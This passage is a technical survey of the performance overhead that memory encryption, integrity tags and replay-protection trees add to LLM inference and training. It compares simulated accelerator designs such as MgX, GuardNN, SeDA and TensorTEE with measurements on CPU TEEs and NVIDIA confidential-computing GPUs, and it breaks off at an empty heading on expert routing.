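# Performance cost of memory encryption and integrity for LLM inference and training

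## How memory encryption works and why generating tokens is limited by memory bandwidth

With memory encryption, the processor's hardware encrypts data as it writes to external memory and decrypts the data as it reads them back, so a person who taps the memory wires or controls the rest of the machine sees only scrambled bytes. The processor usually also protects the data's integrity by storing a short check value with them, which it uses to detect whether anyone has changed the data when it reads them again.

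Cloud providers offer both techniques under the name confidential computing. The processor sets up a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The customer can verify remotely which software runs inside it.

The secrets to protect in a large language model are its users' prompts, the answers they receive, and the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that its developer paid to train. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) lists cloud providers, cluster administrators and other tenants of the same machine among the possible attackers. Homomorphic encryption, a purely cryptographic defense that computes on data without ever decrypting them, can slow computation by a factor of up to 10,000, according to the paper. Hardware protection slows it far less, by an amount that depends on what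 limits the chip's speed. When a language model generates text, that limit is mostly how fast the chip can read data from memory.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. It then produces its answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the decode steps cannot run in parallel, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again at every step.

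In both phases, the model computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when it processes later tokens. The chip stores them in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and decode reads all of it at every step.

Reading all the weights to produce a single token is wasteful, so a server processes several requests together, in a group called a batch. Each pass over the weights then produces one token for every request in the batch. Requests can't share the KV cache in the same way, because each has its own. For this reason, Patel and Singh (2026) conclude in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that attention, the part of the model that reads the cache, is limited by memory bandwidth during generation at any batch size, so faster arithmetic would not help.

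Hardware trends have made the memory bandwidth bottleneck worse. The 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

### A decode step in numbers

A decode step cannot end before the last byte it needs has arrived. That gives a lower bound:

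time per decode step ≥ (bytes read) / (memory bandwidth)

The online guide *How To Scale Your Model* applies this to Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, running on Google's TPU v5e. Each chip has 16 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacked DRAM inside the same package as the processor die) and reads it at 820 GB per second. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 70 GB and fits on eight chips, which together read 6,560 GB per second. Reading the weights once therefore takes 70 / 6,560 seconds, or 10.7 milliseconds.

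The chips must also read the KV cache at each step. By the guide's figures, the cache needs 160 KiB per token, or about 1.34 GB for a request with 8,192 tokens of context. With one such request, the step takes at least 10.9 ms, so the eight chips produce at most 92 tokens per second. With 32 such requests, they must read 70 GB of weights and 43 GB of cache, and the step takes at least 17.2 ms. Each user waits somewhat longer for a token, but the total rises to about 1,860 tokens per second, twenty times as many from the same hardware.

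At two operations per weight and request, the arithmetic for that 32-request step would take less than 3 ms at the chips' peak speed, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. A larger batch keeps them busier. In this example, the arithmetic on the weights takes as long as reading them at a batch size of about 120. With two bytes per weight, that batch size is 240, which is the chip's peak arithmetic rate (197 trillion operations per second) divided by its bandwidth in bytes per second. Even with larger batches, the chips must still read the caches from memory, and the guide finds that KV-cache bandwidth limits Llama 3 70B in almost all the configurations it considers. Real systems are slower than these bounds, which the guide treats as accurate to within a factor of 1.5 unless the batch is large or the chips exchange a lot of data.

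In prefill, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the same eight chips need about 0.7 seconds at perfect efficiency for the arithmetic on the weights alone, but they can read those weights in the 10.7 ms calculated earlier. If memory protection makes the chips fetch 10% more bytes, the extra reads fit easily within prefill's arithmetic time, whereas a bandwidth-bound decode step takes 10% longer.

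### Encrypting what leaves the chip

An early commercial design came with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE for single applications. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes a design in which only the inside of the CPU package is trusted, not the DRAM outside it. An engine at the package boundary encrypts every block that leaves and decrypts every block that returns. Caches and arithmetic units inside the package work on unencrypted data, so the computation itself runs at its usual speed.

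Memory encryption normally uses AES, which turns each 16-byte block of data into another 16-byte block using a secret key. A CPU moves data in 64-byte lines, so each line contains four AES blocks.

The most direct method is to encrypt the data itself with AES. Intel's current server processors do this in a mode called XTS, which includes the memory address in the calculation so that identical data at different addresses encrypts differently. The XTS engine is in the direct path to the external memory buses (Intel, 2026). Decrypting a block requires only the key and the block's address, so the scheme doesn't need to store extra data for each block.

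With XTS-based encryption, the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext under a given key, so an attacker who can watch the memory bus over time can build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to data. Intel (2025) acknowledges this weakness. In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used a device on the memory bus to build such a dictionary for SGX. Intel replied that such physical attacks are outside the protection XTS-based encryption offers.

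Counter mode avoids the dictionary. The engine feeds AES a counter, which consists of the address and a version number that goes up at each write to that address. The output is a pad of random-looking bits, and the engine combines it with the data bit by bit using XOR (exclusive or). Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, write this as:

ciphertext = plaintext XOR AES(address, version number)

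Combining the ciphertext with the same pad again restores the plaintext. If the processor already has the version number, it can compute the pad while the data are still on their way from memory, which hides most of the time AES takes. With XTS, decryption can't start until the data arrive.

The drawback is that a pad must never be used twice. Anyone who XORs two ciphertexts made with the same pad cancels out the pad and gets the XOR of the two plaintexts, which is often enough to recover both. The version number prevents this reuse. A general-purpose processor cannot predict how often a program will have written to a given address, so it has to store the version numbers, and there are too many to keep on the chip. SGX's original engine attached a 56-bit (7-byte) version number to every 64-byte block, an overhead that Hua and colleagues put at 11% in both storage and bandwidth.

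### Tags, replay and the integrity tree

Encryption by itself does not stop tampering. In counter mode, an attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips exactly that bit of the plaintext, even without knowing its value. The processor therefore computes a message authentication code (MAC), a keyed checksum over the ciphertext, the address and, in counter mode, the version number, and stores it beside the data as a tag. On every read, it repeats the calculation and compares the result with the stored tag. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid tag for altered data or, because the checksum includes the address, move a valid block elsewhere without detection.

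What an attacker can still do is put back something that used to be genuine. Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues (2022), in *SecDDR*, go through this replay attack step by step:

1. The attacker copies a block and its tag from some address.
2. The program later writes a new value to that address, with a new tag.
3. The attacker overwrites both with the old copy.
4. The processor reads the address, and the check passes, because the old tag does match the old data at that address.

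In a language model, the stale block might be part of the KV cache from an earlier request. The attack takes effort because it requires a device on the memory bus or a maliciously modified memory module. Storing a version number in the same memory doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can restore the matching version number along with the data and the tag (*Secure Scattered Memory*, 2024).

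To detect replay, the processor has to keep some up-to-date information where the attacker cannot reach it. An integrity tree makes that information small enough to stay on the chip. *Memory Encryption Engine* (Gueron, 2016) describes the SGX tree, which packs eight 56-bit counters and one 56-bit tag into each 64-byte line. At the lowest level, the counters are the version numbers of eight data blocks. The line's tag depends on those eight counters and on a counter in a line one level up, which has one counter for each of eight lines below it. Each level is one-eighth the size of the level below, and the root stays inside the processor.

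Each write also increments the counters above it in the tree. An attacker who restores an old version number must therefore also restore the line above it, then the line above that, and so on, or the tags will not match. The attacker cannot overwrite the root because it never leaves the chip, so the mismatch is detected there at the latest.

The tree only has to prove that each version number is current. It doesn't have to cover the data too, because each data tag already includes the version number. *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020) credits this approach to the Bonsai Merkle Tree, which Intel's engineers adopted for SGX.

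The integrity tree gets taller as the protected memory grows. If each level is an eighth the size of the one below, reducing 128 MB of data to a single line takes seven levels, and 64 GB takes ten. An on-chip cache of recently verified lines reduces the number of levels to check, but only when the program returns to the same region of memory. According to *SecScale* (2024), the performance overhead limited the original SGX to between 128 and 256 MB of protected memory, and Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to large servers. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which run a whole virtual machine in encrypted memory, have no such tree either, and Intel states that TDX does not defend against replay of memory through physical attacks.

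### Which protections use up bandwidth

For decode, the thing to ask of each mechanism is how many bytes it adds to a step.

XTS encryption adds no memory traffic. It delays each read slightly, but a chip that streams weights keeps many reads in flight at once, so a small constant delay hardly changes the rate at which they arrive. This holds as long as the encryption engines can keep up with the full memory bandwidth. Engines that fast take up chip area and use power, and the AES engines for counter mode also take up chip area.

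Version numbers stored in memory add traffic, as does every line of the integrity tree that the processor fetches to check them. Whether tags add traffic depends on where they are stored. In an example from Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues, an 8-byte tag for a 64-byte block adds 12.5% more bytes if it is transferred as ordinary data. Intel avoids this by storing a shorter tag, of 28 or 29 bits, in the part of server memory reserved for error-correcting codes (ECC). The bus already carries those bits with the data, and Intel reports no additional bandwidth overhead. This leaves less room for error correction, which makes the memory less reliable. Intel's design is for server memory, so it doesn't show whether the HBM on a modern GPU has room for tags.

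Suppose the eight chips in the 32-request example stored a 7-byte version number and an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes and fetched all of them at each step. They would then read about 139 GB instead of 113 GB, and the step would take at least 21.3 ms instead of 17.2 ms, not counting the tree. This is the crudest arrangement, with every block of a 70 GB model carrying its own metadata. Simulation studies differ mainly on how much of that metadata a chip built for neural networks can do without.

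### What each kind of system protects

Published figures on the cost of protection come from three kinds of system, which do not protect the same things.

| Kind of system | Where the figures come from | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated accelerators | Simulation of proposed designs | Off-chip DRAM, with encryption and tags and usually with a defence against replay |
| CPU TEEs (SGX, TDX) | Measurements on servers on sale today | DRAM, and the links between CPU sockets |
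| GPUs in NVIDIA's confidential-computing (CC) mode | Measurements on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | The link between CPU and GPU and, from Blackwell, the links between GPUs |

Only the simulated designs in the table aim to give a neural-network chip the complete set of defences. Hua and colleagues, for example, assume an adversary who controls the whole software stack and may also have physical access to the accelerator's DRAM. No customer can rent such a chip, so the reliability of the figures depends on the simulator and the baseline used.

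CPU TEEs encrypt data moving between the processor and main memory, so measurements on them include the overhead of reading weights from encrypted memory. Chrapek and colleagues made such measurements, though on processors with far less memory bandwidth than a GPU. They also note that a dedicated cryptographic unit encrypts data passing between CPU sockets.

CC mode extends a CPU's TEE to the GPU. Tanya Verma and Jules Drean work at Tinfoil, a company that serves language models inside TEEs. Their paper, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), lists what the combined system encrypts: the CPU's own DRAM, data crossing between the CPU and GPU, and, on Blackwell, traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. They say that HBM is not encrypted, though other sources differ on this for Blackwell. In their measurements, the cost comes from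 the encrypted links, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), from the company Confidential.ai, also reports that CC mode does not affect GPU computation. The cost in the last row of the table therefore comes mostly from commands and messages, and a low figure there does not show that the figure in the first row is also low.

### Converting latency into throughput

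Authors also report their results in different units. Some give the increase in latency, meaning the extra time per token. Others give the throughput loss, the percentage of tokens per second lost against the same set-up without protection. The second number is always smaller. A server that needed 20 ms per token and now needs 30 has become 50% slower by the clock, and its output has fallen from 50 tokens per second to 33.3, a loss of 33%. In general, if the time per token grows by a fraction x,

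throughput loss = x / (1 + x)

The percentage increase in latency and the percentage loss in throughput are nearly equal for small overheads but diverge as the overhead grows. Taking 5% more time reduces throughput by 4.8%. Doubling the latency, which an author may report as a 100% overhead, reduces throughput by 50%, and no latency increase can bring the loss to 100%. In the example with version numbers and tags, the step took 23% longer, which reduced throughput by 19%.

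The formula assumes that the batch stays the same and that decode takes up all the time. Real runs also include prefill and some waiting, so measurements fit the formula only roughly. Verma and Drean report both time per token and decode throughput for Kimi K2.6, a large model split over eight Blackwell GPUs. With 32 simultaneous requests, the time per token rose by 49% and the system kept 70% of its decode throughput, where the formula predicts 67%. With a single request, the time per token rose by 118% and the system kept 52%, where the formula predicts 46%.

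## The case that protecting off-chip memory is expensive

A chip that already uses all its memory bandwidth has none to spare for tags and version numbers. Slow encryption engines also limit its speed, because data can't reach the arithmetic units faster than the engines decrypt it.

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups of computer architects simulated accelerators with protected memory. They found that methods borrowed from CPUs reduced the chip's speed by 13% to 91%, depending on the program. These results are dated in one respect, because the simulated programs were small image-recognition networks and general GPU programs such as graph searches, not large language models. Most of the groups measured instructions per cycle (IPC), which is proportional to throughput for a fixed program and clock speed.

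### Encryption engines slower than the memory bus

*SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) simulates an old NVIDIA card, the GTX 480, in GPGPU-Sim, a program that models a GPU cycle by cycle. The card's GDDR5 memory sits on separate chips beside the GPU, so an attacker can tap the wires between them. Each of the simulated GPU's six memory controllers had one AES engine that processed 8 GB per second, for a total of 48 GB per second. The memory bus could carry about 177 GB per second, based on the bus width and transfer rate given in the paper. A program that only read memory would therefore run at just 27% of its unencrypted speed.

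Real programs do some arithmetic on each byte, so they lost less. Matrix multiplication lost 45% to 54% of its IPC. Three complete image-recognition networks lost 30% to 38%, and their latency rose by 39% to 60%. Convolution layers, which do a lot of arithmetic, lost up to 40%, while pooling layers, which are more bandwidth-bound and closer to LLM decode, lost up to 50%.

Counter mode did no better than direct encryption, in which the engine applies AES to the data itself. Counter mode shortens each read, which helps a CPU, but a GPU gains little because it runs thousands of threads and can work on some while others wait for memory. The simulated GPU was slowed by the engines' limited throughput, and counter mode doesn't reduce their load because they have to produce one byte of pad for each byte of data. The counters also increased memory accesses by 31% to 35%, but this caused little further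 slowdown because the bottleneck was the engines, not the memory.

The GPU would have needed 23 encryption engines, each handling 8 GB per second, to match the memory bus. Zuo and colleagues ruled this out because of the area and power required, and chose to encrypt less data instead. Their design, SEAL, leaves the half of the weights with the smallest values unencrypted and stores each counter beside its data, which cut the performance loss to between 5% and 7%. In their tests, an attacker who read the unencrypted half could not build a better copy of the model than one who had read no weights. But the tests used small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence that half of a language model's weights can safely be left readable.

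Yuan, Yudha and colleagues later simulated a newer NVIDIA design, Volta, in *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs*. They removed the engine bottleneck by using 64 AES engines of 13.6 GB per second each, enough to match the memory bandwidth of 868 GB per second. Direct encryption without integrity protection then reduced IPC by 1.3% on average, or by 5.9% if each decryption took four times as long. The SEAL experiment used different programs, but most of the gap between its loss of 30% or more and the 1.3% loss here comes from the ratio of engine throughput to memory bandwidth.

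Yuan and colleagues also found that half as many engines were enough for most of their programs, but that result may not carry over to decode. In those runs, metadata traffic was already slowing the memory-intensive programs, which hid the shortage of engines. They caution that the shortage may appear once a designer removes that traffic.

### Extra traffic from tags and version numbers

Fast engines don't reduce metadata traffic. Hua and colleagues measured this traffic in the baseline for their own design, MgX, which avoids most of it by computing version numbers on the chip. The baseline is a general-purpose scheme modelled on SGX, with the same 64-byte blocks, 56-bit version numbers and eight-way integrity tree. A 4 KB on-chip cache holds recently used metadata.

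They applied this scheme to CHaiDNN, an open-source neural-network accelerator from the chip maker Xilinx, and simulated it with two channels of DDR3 memory, which is far slower than HBM. They tested four image-recognition networks, the largest of which was ResNet-50. The training figures are rough because CHaiDNN can't train networks, so they approximated training with inference operations of the same shape and left out the weight update.

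On average, the scheme increased memory accesses by 29.0% for inference and 33.9% for training. Inference took 1.15 times as long as on the unprotected accelerator and training took 1.24 times as long, which reduced throughput by 13% and 19%.

A short calculation gives nearly the same traffic. For each 64-byte block of data, the chip must fetch:

- an 8-byte tag, which adds 8/64, or 12.5%;
- its share of a 64-byte line of version numbers. One line serves eight blocks, so the share is again 8 bytes, or 12.5%;
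- its share of the tree above, whose levels add 1/8, 1/64 and so on of the version-number traffic.

The total is

12.5% + 12.5% × (1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + ...) = 12.5% + 14.3% ≈ 27%

The simulated 29.0% is slightly higher, as expected if the small cache sometimes discards a line that the chip later reuses. Hua and colleagues attribute the higher figure for training to more frequent evictions from that cache.

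The height of the tree also hardly matters when a program reads straight through memory, because each extra level adds only an eighth as much traffic as the one below it. In the simulation, going from four levels (covering 128 MB) to six (covering 8 GB) changed the running time by less than 0.2%. The tall trees that large memories require are therefore a smaller problem for streaming programs than for programs that jump around in memory.

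Running time rose less than traffic because arithmetic was the limit in some layers, which left idle memory time for the extra accesses, and because the accelerator could often write data back in the background. Decode benefits little from either, since it consists almost entirely of reads that must finish before the arithmetic can proceed. Throughput fell by 19% in the earlier 32-request example, which left out the tree, and would fall by 21% with this whole scheme.

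The simulation supports this reasoning. The overhead was much higher with one memory channel than with two, because a single channel makes the accelerator more bandwidth-bound. Bandwidth was not the main limit with two channels, since doubling them to four shortened ResNet-50's running time without protection by only 10%.

### Why a larger metadata cache barely helps

An obvious remedy is to keep more of the metadata on the chip, and a small cache does help. When the chip fetches a line of version numbers for one block, it can reuse that line for the next seven. Without a cache, it would fetch a 64-byte line of version numbers for every 64-byte block of data, which would double the traffic before counting tags or the tree.

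A larger cache adds little benefit, because once the chip has used all eight version numbers in a line, it doesn't need that line again until its next pass over the same data. To keep the line until then, the cache would have to hold the metadata for everything the chip reads in between. In Hua and colleagues' simulation, increasing the cache from 1 KB to 2 KB reduced the traffic, but further increases helped less, and the running time varied by less than 1.2% over all the sizes they tried.

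Each decode pass reads all the weights. For the 70 GB model, the tags, version numbers and tree would occupy about 19 GB, far more than any on-chip cache can hold and more than the entire HBM of one of the eight chips in the example.

GPU caches have the same limit at a larger scale. Yuan and colleagues increased the metadata caches on their simulated Volta GPU from 192 KB to 6 MB, the size of its entire second-level cache, and the average performance loss was still 46%.

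### Protected memory on simulated GPUs

The highest losses come from simulations of GPUs with the full set of defences. These designs respond to earlier proposals for GPU TEEs, which left the GPU's own memory unencrypted. One of those proposals, Graviton, assumed that attackers cannot reach memory stacked inside the GPU package, as HBM is. Na, Lee and colleagues, who proposed one of the newer designs in *Common Counters*, point out that many GPUs use GDDR memory on separate chips, where that assumption fails.

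Counter mode, tags and an integrity tree together cut IPC by 65.9% on average across the 14 programs that Yuan and colleagues tested, and by 91% in the worst case, lbm. They then added the protections one at a time, this time merging duplicate requests for the same metadata, which they had not done in the 65.9% run.

| Protection on the simulated Volta GPU | Average loss of IPC |
|---|---|
| Direct encryption only | 1.3% |
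| Direct encryption and tags | 42.7% |
| Direct encryption, tags and tree | 71.9% |
| Counter mode only | 33.1% |
| Counter mode and tree | 43.9% |
| Counter mode, tags and tree | 63.5% |

Encryption alone adds little overhead if it needs no counters, and all the other rows involve metadata. Replay protection adds more overhead with direct encryption than with counter-based encryption, because direct encryption has no counters for the integrity tree to cover. The tree has to cover the tags instead, which take up eight times as much memory as counters would.

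Metadata slowed only the programs that needed the memory bandwidth. Three programs that used less than 2% of the bandwidth had almost no slowdown, even though metadata made up 63% to 75% of their memory traffic. Decode uses much more of the bandwidth, as do programs like lbm.

However, the metadata for 4 GB of data, made up of counters, tags and a tree, took only 290 MB, or 7.1%. This design used more compact counters than SGX, with 7 bits per 128-byte block plus a larger counter that 128 blocks share. If the GPU had fetched each byte of metadata once per pass over the data, even a program that used all the bandwidth would have lost less than 7%. Most of the 63.5% therefore came from fetching the same metadata repeatedly, or fetching lines and using only a small part of them.

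*PSSM* (Yuan, Solihin and Zhou, 2021) traced part of this waste to the way GPUs spread data over memory. The simulated GPU divides its memory into 32 partitions, each with its own controller, and places consecutive 256-byte pieces of data in different partitions. One line of counters covers 16 KB of data, which is spread over many partitions, and each of those partitions has to fetch its own copy of the line. Even with unlimited metadata caches, the average slowdown with this layout was still 13%.

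Their design gives each partition its own counters and its own tree. It also rearranges the metadata to suit GPU caches, which fetch memory in 32-byte pieces, and uses one tag for each 128-byte line instead of one for each piece. The average performance loss fell from 59.2% to 16.8%, and from 29.5% to 5.2% for encryption without integrity protection. So much of the original slowdown came from copying a CPU design onto a GPU, though losing one-sixth of performance would still be expensive for a company that runs thousands of GPUs.

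The overhead from irregular memory access is harder to reduce. When a program reads small pieces of data from scattered addresses, it uses only a few of the counters and tags in each line it fetches. According to *Plutus* (2023), a later design for protected GPU memory, metadata can then take more than 200% extra bandwidth. Language models mostly read their weights in long consecutive runs, so this figure is weak evidence about the overhead during decode.

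The same caution applies to some programs that resemble decode. Na and colleagues simulated another NVIDIA card, the TITAN X Pascal, with compact counters of the same kind and a 16 KB counter cache. The memory-intensive programs they tested lost between 45.2% and 77.6% of their IPC. Four of these programs, including the one that lost the most, multiply matrices by vectors, as a language model does with its weights when it decodes a single request. But in these four, threads that run together read addresses far apart, which makes poor use of each line of counters. Well-tuned inference code reads neighbouring addresses together and should lose less.

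Na and colleagues recovered most of the loss by using regularities in how often GPU programs write to memory. Much of a program's data is copied from the CPU once, and the GPU then only reads it. Other data structures are rewritten in full, so all their blocks have the same number of writes. In both cases, long stretches of memory have identical counters. Their design keeps up to 15 common counter values on the chip, along with a small cached table that records which value applies to each 128 KB segment. If the blocks in a segment have different counters, the GPU uses the individual counters in memory. One 128-byte line of the table covers 32 MB of data, compared with 16 KB for a line of ordinary counters.

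In tests on 28 programs, the average performance loss was 20.7% with the ordinary compact counters, 11.5% with an improved CPU design called Morphable Counters, and 2.9% with common counters. These figures assume that tags travel with the data in the memory's error-correction chip and so take no extra bandwidth. When the GPU had to fetch the tags separately, the loss with common counters rose to 13.9%, most of it due to the tags.

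## The case that an accelerator can protect its memory almost for free

Common counters work because GPU programs write to memory in regular ways. Memory accesses are even more regular on a chip built only for neural networks. The chip runs the layers in a known order, so it can compute version numbers instead of storing them. It also moves data in blocks of several kilobytes, so it can use one tag for a large block. In simulations, designs that do both are from under 1% to about 10% slower than an unprotected chip, but few of the simulated programs were language models, and none generated text token by token.

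### Computing version numbers on the chip

Hua and colleagues based MgX on two requirements. The chip must never write to the same address twice with the same version number, because that would reuse a pad. When it reads an address, it must use the version number of the latest write to that address, or the decrypted data will be garbage. Different addresses can share a version number, because the address is also an input to the pad.

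For inference, the chip can generate all the version numbers it needs from two on-chip counters. One increases when the chip loads a new model and serves as the version number for all the weights, which don't change while the model runs. The other increases with each new input. The chip combines this second counter with the layer number to get the version number for that layer's output, and recomputes it when the next layer reads the output. With 64-bit version numbers and fewer than 256 layers, the chip can process 2^56 inputs before it needs a new key. In training, the weight counter increases at each update. Gradients use the same version numbers as the matching layer outputs, which is safe because they have different addresses.

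MgX's version numbers never leave the chip, so an attacker can't restore an old one, and MgX needs no integrity tree. If an attacker puts back an old block with its old tag, the check fails because the chip computes the tag with the current version number. The only metadata left in memory is the tags. CHaiDNN, the accelerator in the simulation, reads and writes several kilobytes at a time, so Hua and colleagues used one 8-byte tag for each 1 KB of data.

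On the same simulated system and image-recognition networks as the general-purpose baseline, MgX increased memory accesses by an average of 0.8% for inference and 0.2% for training. Running time rose by less than 1% on every network, whereas the baseline increased it by an average of 15% for inference and 24% for training.

The inference figure matches the relative size of the tags, which is 8/1,024, or 0.78%. The training figure is lower than this ratio predicts, and Hua and colleagues don't explain why. Like the baseline's training figure, it is a rough estimate.

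The most useful result for decode comes from a test with reduced memory bandwidth. When Hua and colleagues removed one of the two memory channels, the unprotected accelerator took 72% longer to run ResNet-50, so memory was clearly the bottleneck. With the same single channel, MgX ran almost as fast as the unprotected accelerator.

In a later version of the paper, from 2022, Hua and colleagues report that MgX reduces the average overhead from 28% to 4% for neural-network accelerators, and from 33% to 5% for accelerators that process graphs. They describe their benchmarks as wide-ranging, so 4% is a safer estimate than the original figure of under 1%.

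### Results from other simulations

The same group also built a working prototype, but only of the encryption. In *GuardNN*, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) added AES engines and on-chip version numbers to the CHaiDNN accelerator on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The overhead was at most 3.1% across four image-recognition networks, mostly because the AES engines were too slow. Using four engines instead of three cut the maximum to 1.9%.

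They simulated the full design, with tags, in SCALE-Sim, which models neural-network accelerators, and Ramulator, which models memory. The simulated chip resembled Google's first TPU and used DDR4 memory. The nine workloads included BERT, a language model that analyses text but does not generate it. With Intel's general-purpose scheme, inference took 1.25 times as long as it did without protection, and training took 1.29 times as long.

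GuardNN increased memory traffic by only 2.4% for inference, but its slowdown is less clear. Hua and colleagues report average overheads of "1.05%" for inference and "1.07%" for training. For one network, VGG, they describe an overhead of 1.05 times as 5%, so the averages are probably 5% and 7%, which would be close to the 2022 figure for MgX.

In *Seculator*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2022) measured a much larger slowdown for GuardNN. They compared several schemes on a smaller simulated accelerator with two channels of DDR4, running inference on five image-recognition networks in their own simulator, which they had checked against SCALE-Sim. Compared with no protection, GuardNN was 44% slower, the general-purpose scheme was 32% slower, and TNPU was 22% slower. TNPU keeps version numbers for large blocks in the CPU's protected memory but still uses a tag for every 64 bytes.

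Most of the disagreement over GuardNN comes from the tags. Shrivastava and Sarangi modelled it with one tag per 64-byte block and no tag cache, so each data access required another for the tag. GuardNN's designers intended the blocks to match the chunks that the accelerator moves, which were 512 bytes in their prototype. Shrivastava and Sarangi consider 512-byte blocks impractical for modern image networks. They argue that each layer may read data in a different order, and that large blocks would force it to read the data in the order the previous layer wrote it.

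Their own design, Seculator, avoids the problem by not storing tags for individual blocks. The chip computes a tag for each block it writes and combines the tags with XOR in a register. It does the same for the blocks it reads back. Once the next layer has read everything the previous layer wrote, any mismatch between the two totals reveals tampering. Seculator was 16% faster than TNPU, which implies it was 5% to 10% slower than the unprotected accelerator, depending on whether TNPU's 22% slowdown refers to running time or speed.

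Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SeDA* that Seculator doesn't account for how accelerators divide layers into tiles, the pieces that fit in on-chip memory. Neighbouring tiles can overlap, and consecutive layers can use tiles of different shapes, so the chip may check the same data repeatedly or reject valid data. SeDA uses block sizes that fit the tiles of both layers, then combines the tags into one per layer.

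The SeDA paper compared its scheme with earlier ones on two chips simulated with newer versions of SCALE-Sim and Ramulator. The server chip resembled the first TPU and had 20 GB per second of memory bandwidth. The mobile chip resembled a Samsung phone processor and had 10 GB per second. One of the thirteen workloads was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

| Protection scheme | Slowdown on server chip | Slowdown on mobile chip |
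|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, 64-byte blocks | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| General-purpose, 512-byte blocks | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| MgX, 64-byte blocks | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| MgX, 512-byte blocks | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| SeDA | under 1% | almost none |

Larger blocks reduced the performance loss slightly more than on-chip version numbers did. On the server chip, the general-purpose scheme with 64-byte blocks lowered performance by 22.0%. Larger blocks alone cut that loss to 8.5%, and on-chip version numbers alone cut it to 10.9%.

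The 4.3% for MgX with 512-byte blocks is close to the 4% that its designers published in 2022. Tags alone don't explain the 4.3%, since 8 bytes per 512 add only 1.6% to the traffic. The rest may come from data the chip fetches only to check a tag, which Xuan and colleagues note can happen when large blocks don't line up with the tiles.

These results are also more relevant to decode than they first appear. With 64-byte blocks, MgX increased the server chip's memory traffic by 12.5%, which would reduce throughput by 11.1% if bandwidth alone determined speed. The simulated loss was 10.9%, so the chip was almost entirely bandwidth-bound and had little idle memory time to hide the extra accesses.

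The SeDA result still lacks independent confirmation. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) report the same slowdowns from the same set-up in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, but many of them also worked on SeDA. The newer paper adds an estimate that memory accesses use less than 1.6% more energy than on an unprotected chip.

### A simulation of language-model training

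In *TensorTEE*, Han, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated the training of language models, including a version of GPT-2. They used ZeRO-Offload, a method for training models that don't fit in the accelerator's memory. The accelerator computes the gradients and sends them to the CPU, which updates the weights and sends them back. They simulated the CPU with an extended version of gem5, a widely used simulator, and the accelerator with a cycle-accurate one.

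An initial system that combined an SGX-style CPU with an MgX-style accelerator was very slow, even though MgX adds little overhead inside the accelerator. For GPT-2, transfers between the two chips took 12% of the running time without protection and 53% with it. The chips used different encryption formats, so they had to decrypt and re-encrypt all data at each transfer. The weight update on the CPU also took up to 3.7 times as long, because the CPU fetched version numbers and tags for every 64-byte line.

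TensorTEE protects whole tensors, the large arrays that hold weights and gradients, in the same format on both chips, so encrypted data can move between the chips without conversion. Training was four times as fast as with the earlier kind of protection and 2.1% slower than with no protection.

This is the most direct evidence on language models, but much of it concerns the CPU and the transfers. A laboratory that keeps its whole model in accelerator memory would gain less from a shared format. The simulated accelerator also used GDDR memory, not HBM.

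Han and colleagues also criticize MgX and GuardNN for ignoring the delay that large blocks can cause. The chip can't check a block's tag until it has the whole block, and the computation may stall while it waits. With one tag for a tensor of several megabytes, the wait would be much longer. TensorTEE therefore lets the accelerator compute with unchecked data, tracks every result that depends on them, and releases nothing from the accelerator until the checks have passed. SeDA makes a similar compromise by using a single tag for all of a model's weights, which it can't finish checking until inference ends.

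### Paged KV caches

Model weights fit MgX's assumptions well, because they don't change during inference and the chip reads them in long contiguous stretches. In the earlier 32-request example, each decode step reads 113 GB, of which 70 GB are weights and 43 GB are KV cache.

The cache fits the assumptions in one respect, because the chip writes each token's keys and values once and then only reads them. But servers commonly divide cache memory into small pages and give a page to a new request once the old one has finished. The chip then can't compute a page's version number from the layer and a count of inputs, because they don't show when the current request received the page.

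Hua and colleagues allow the chip to store version numbers that it can't compute, as long as it has room for them. A paged cache would need one per page, since each address in the page is written only once per request. The 32 requests in the example have 262,144 tokens of context in total, which fill 16,384 pages of 16 tokens each. At 8 bytes per page, the version numbers take up 128 KiB. They would easily fit on the TPU-like chip in the GuardNN simulation, which had 24 MB of on-chip memory. Adding a token may also require the chip to recompute the tag of a partly filled block, but the extra reads are tiny compared with the gigabytes read in each step.

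Paging therefore complicates the design without adding much traffic, at least on paper. None of the simulations described here included a paged cache.

The harder problem may be trust, because software on the host CPU usually decides which request gets which page. GuardNN lets an untrusted host supply the version numbers for reads, while the chip generates those for writes. A wrong read number produces garbage but exposes no data. To verify the result, however, the user has to check a signed hash of the instructions the chip executed. On a shared server, those instructions depend partly on other users' requests, so a user could not easily predict the correct hash.

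### Expert routing

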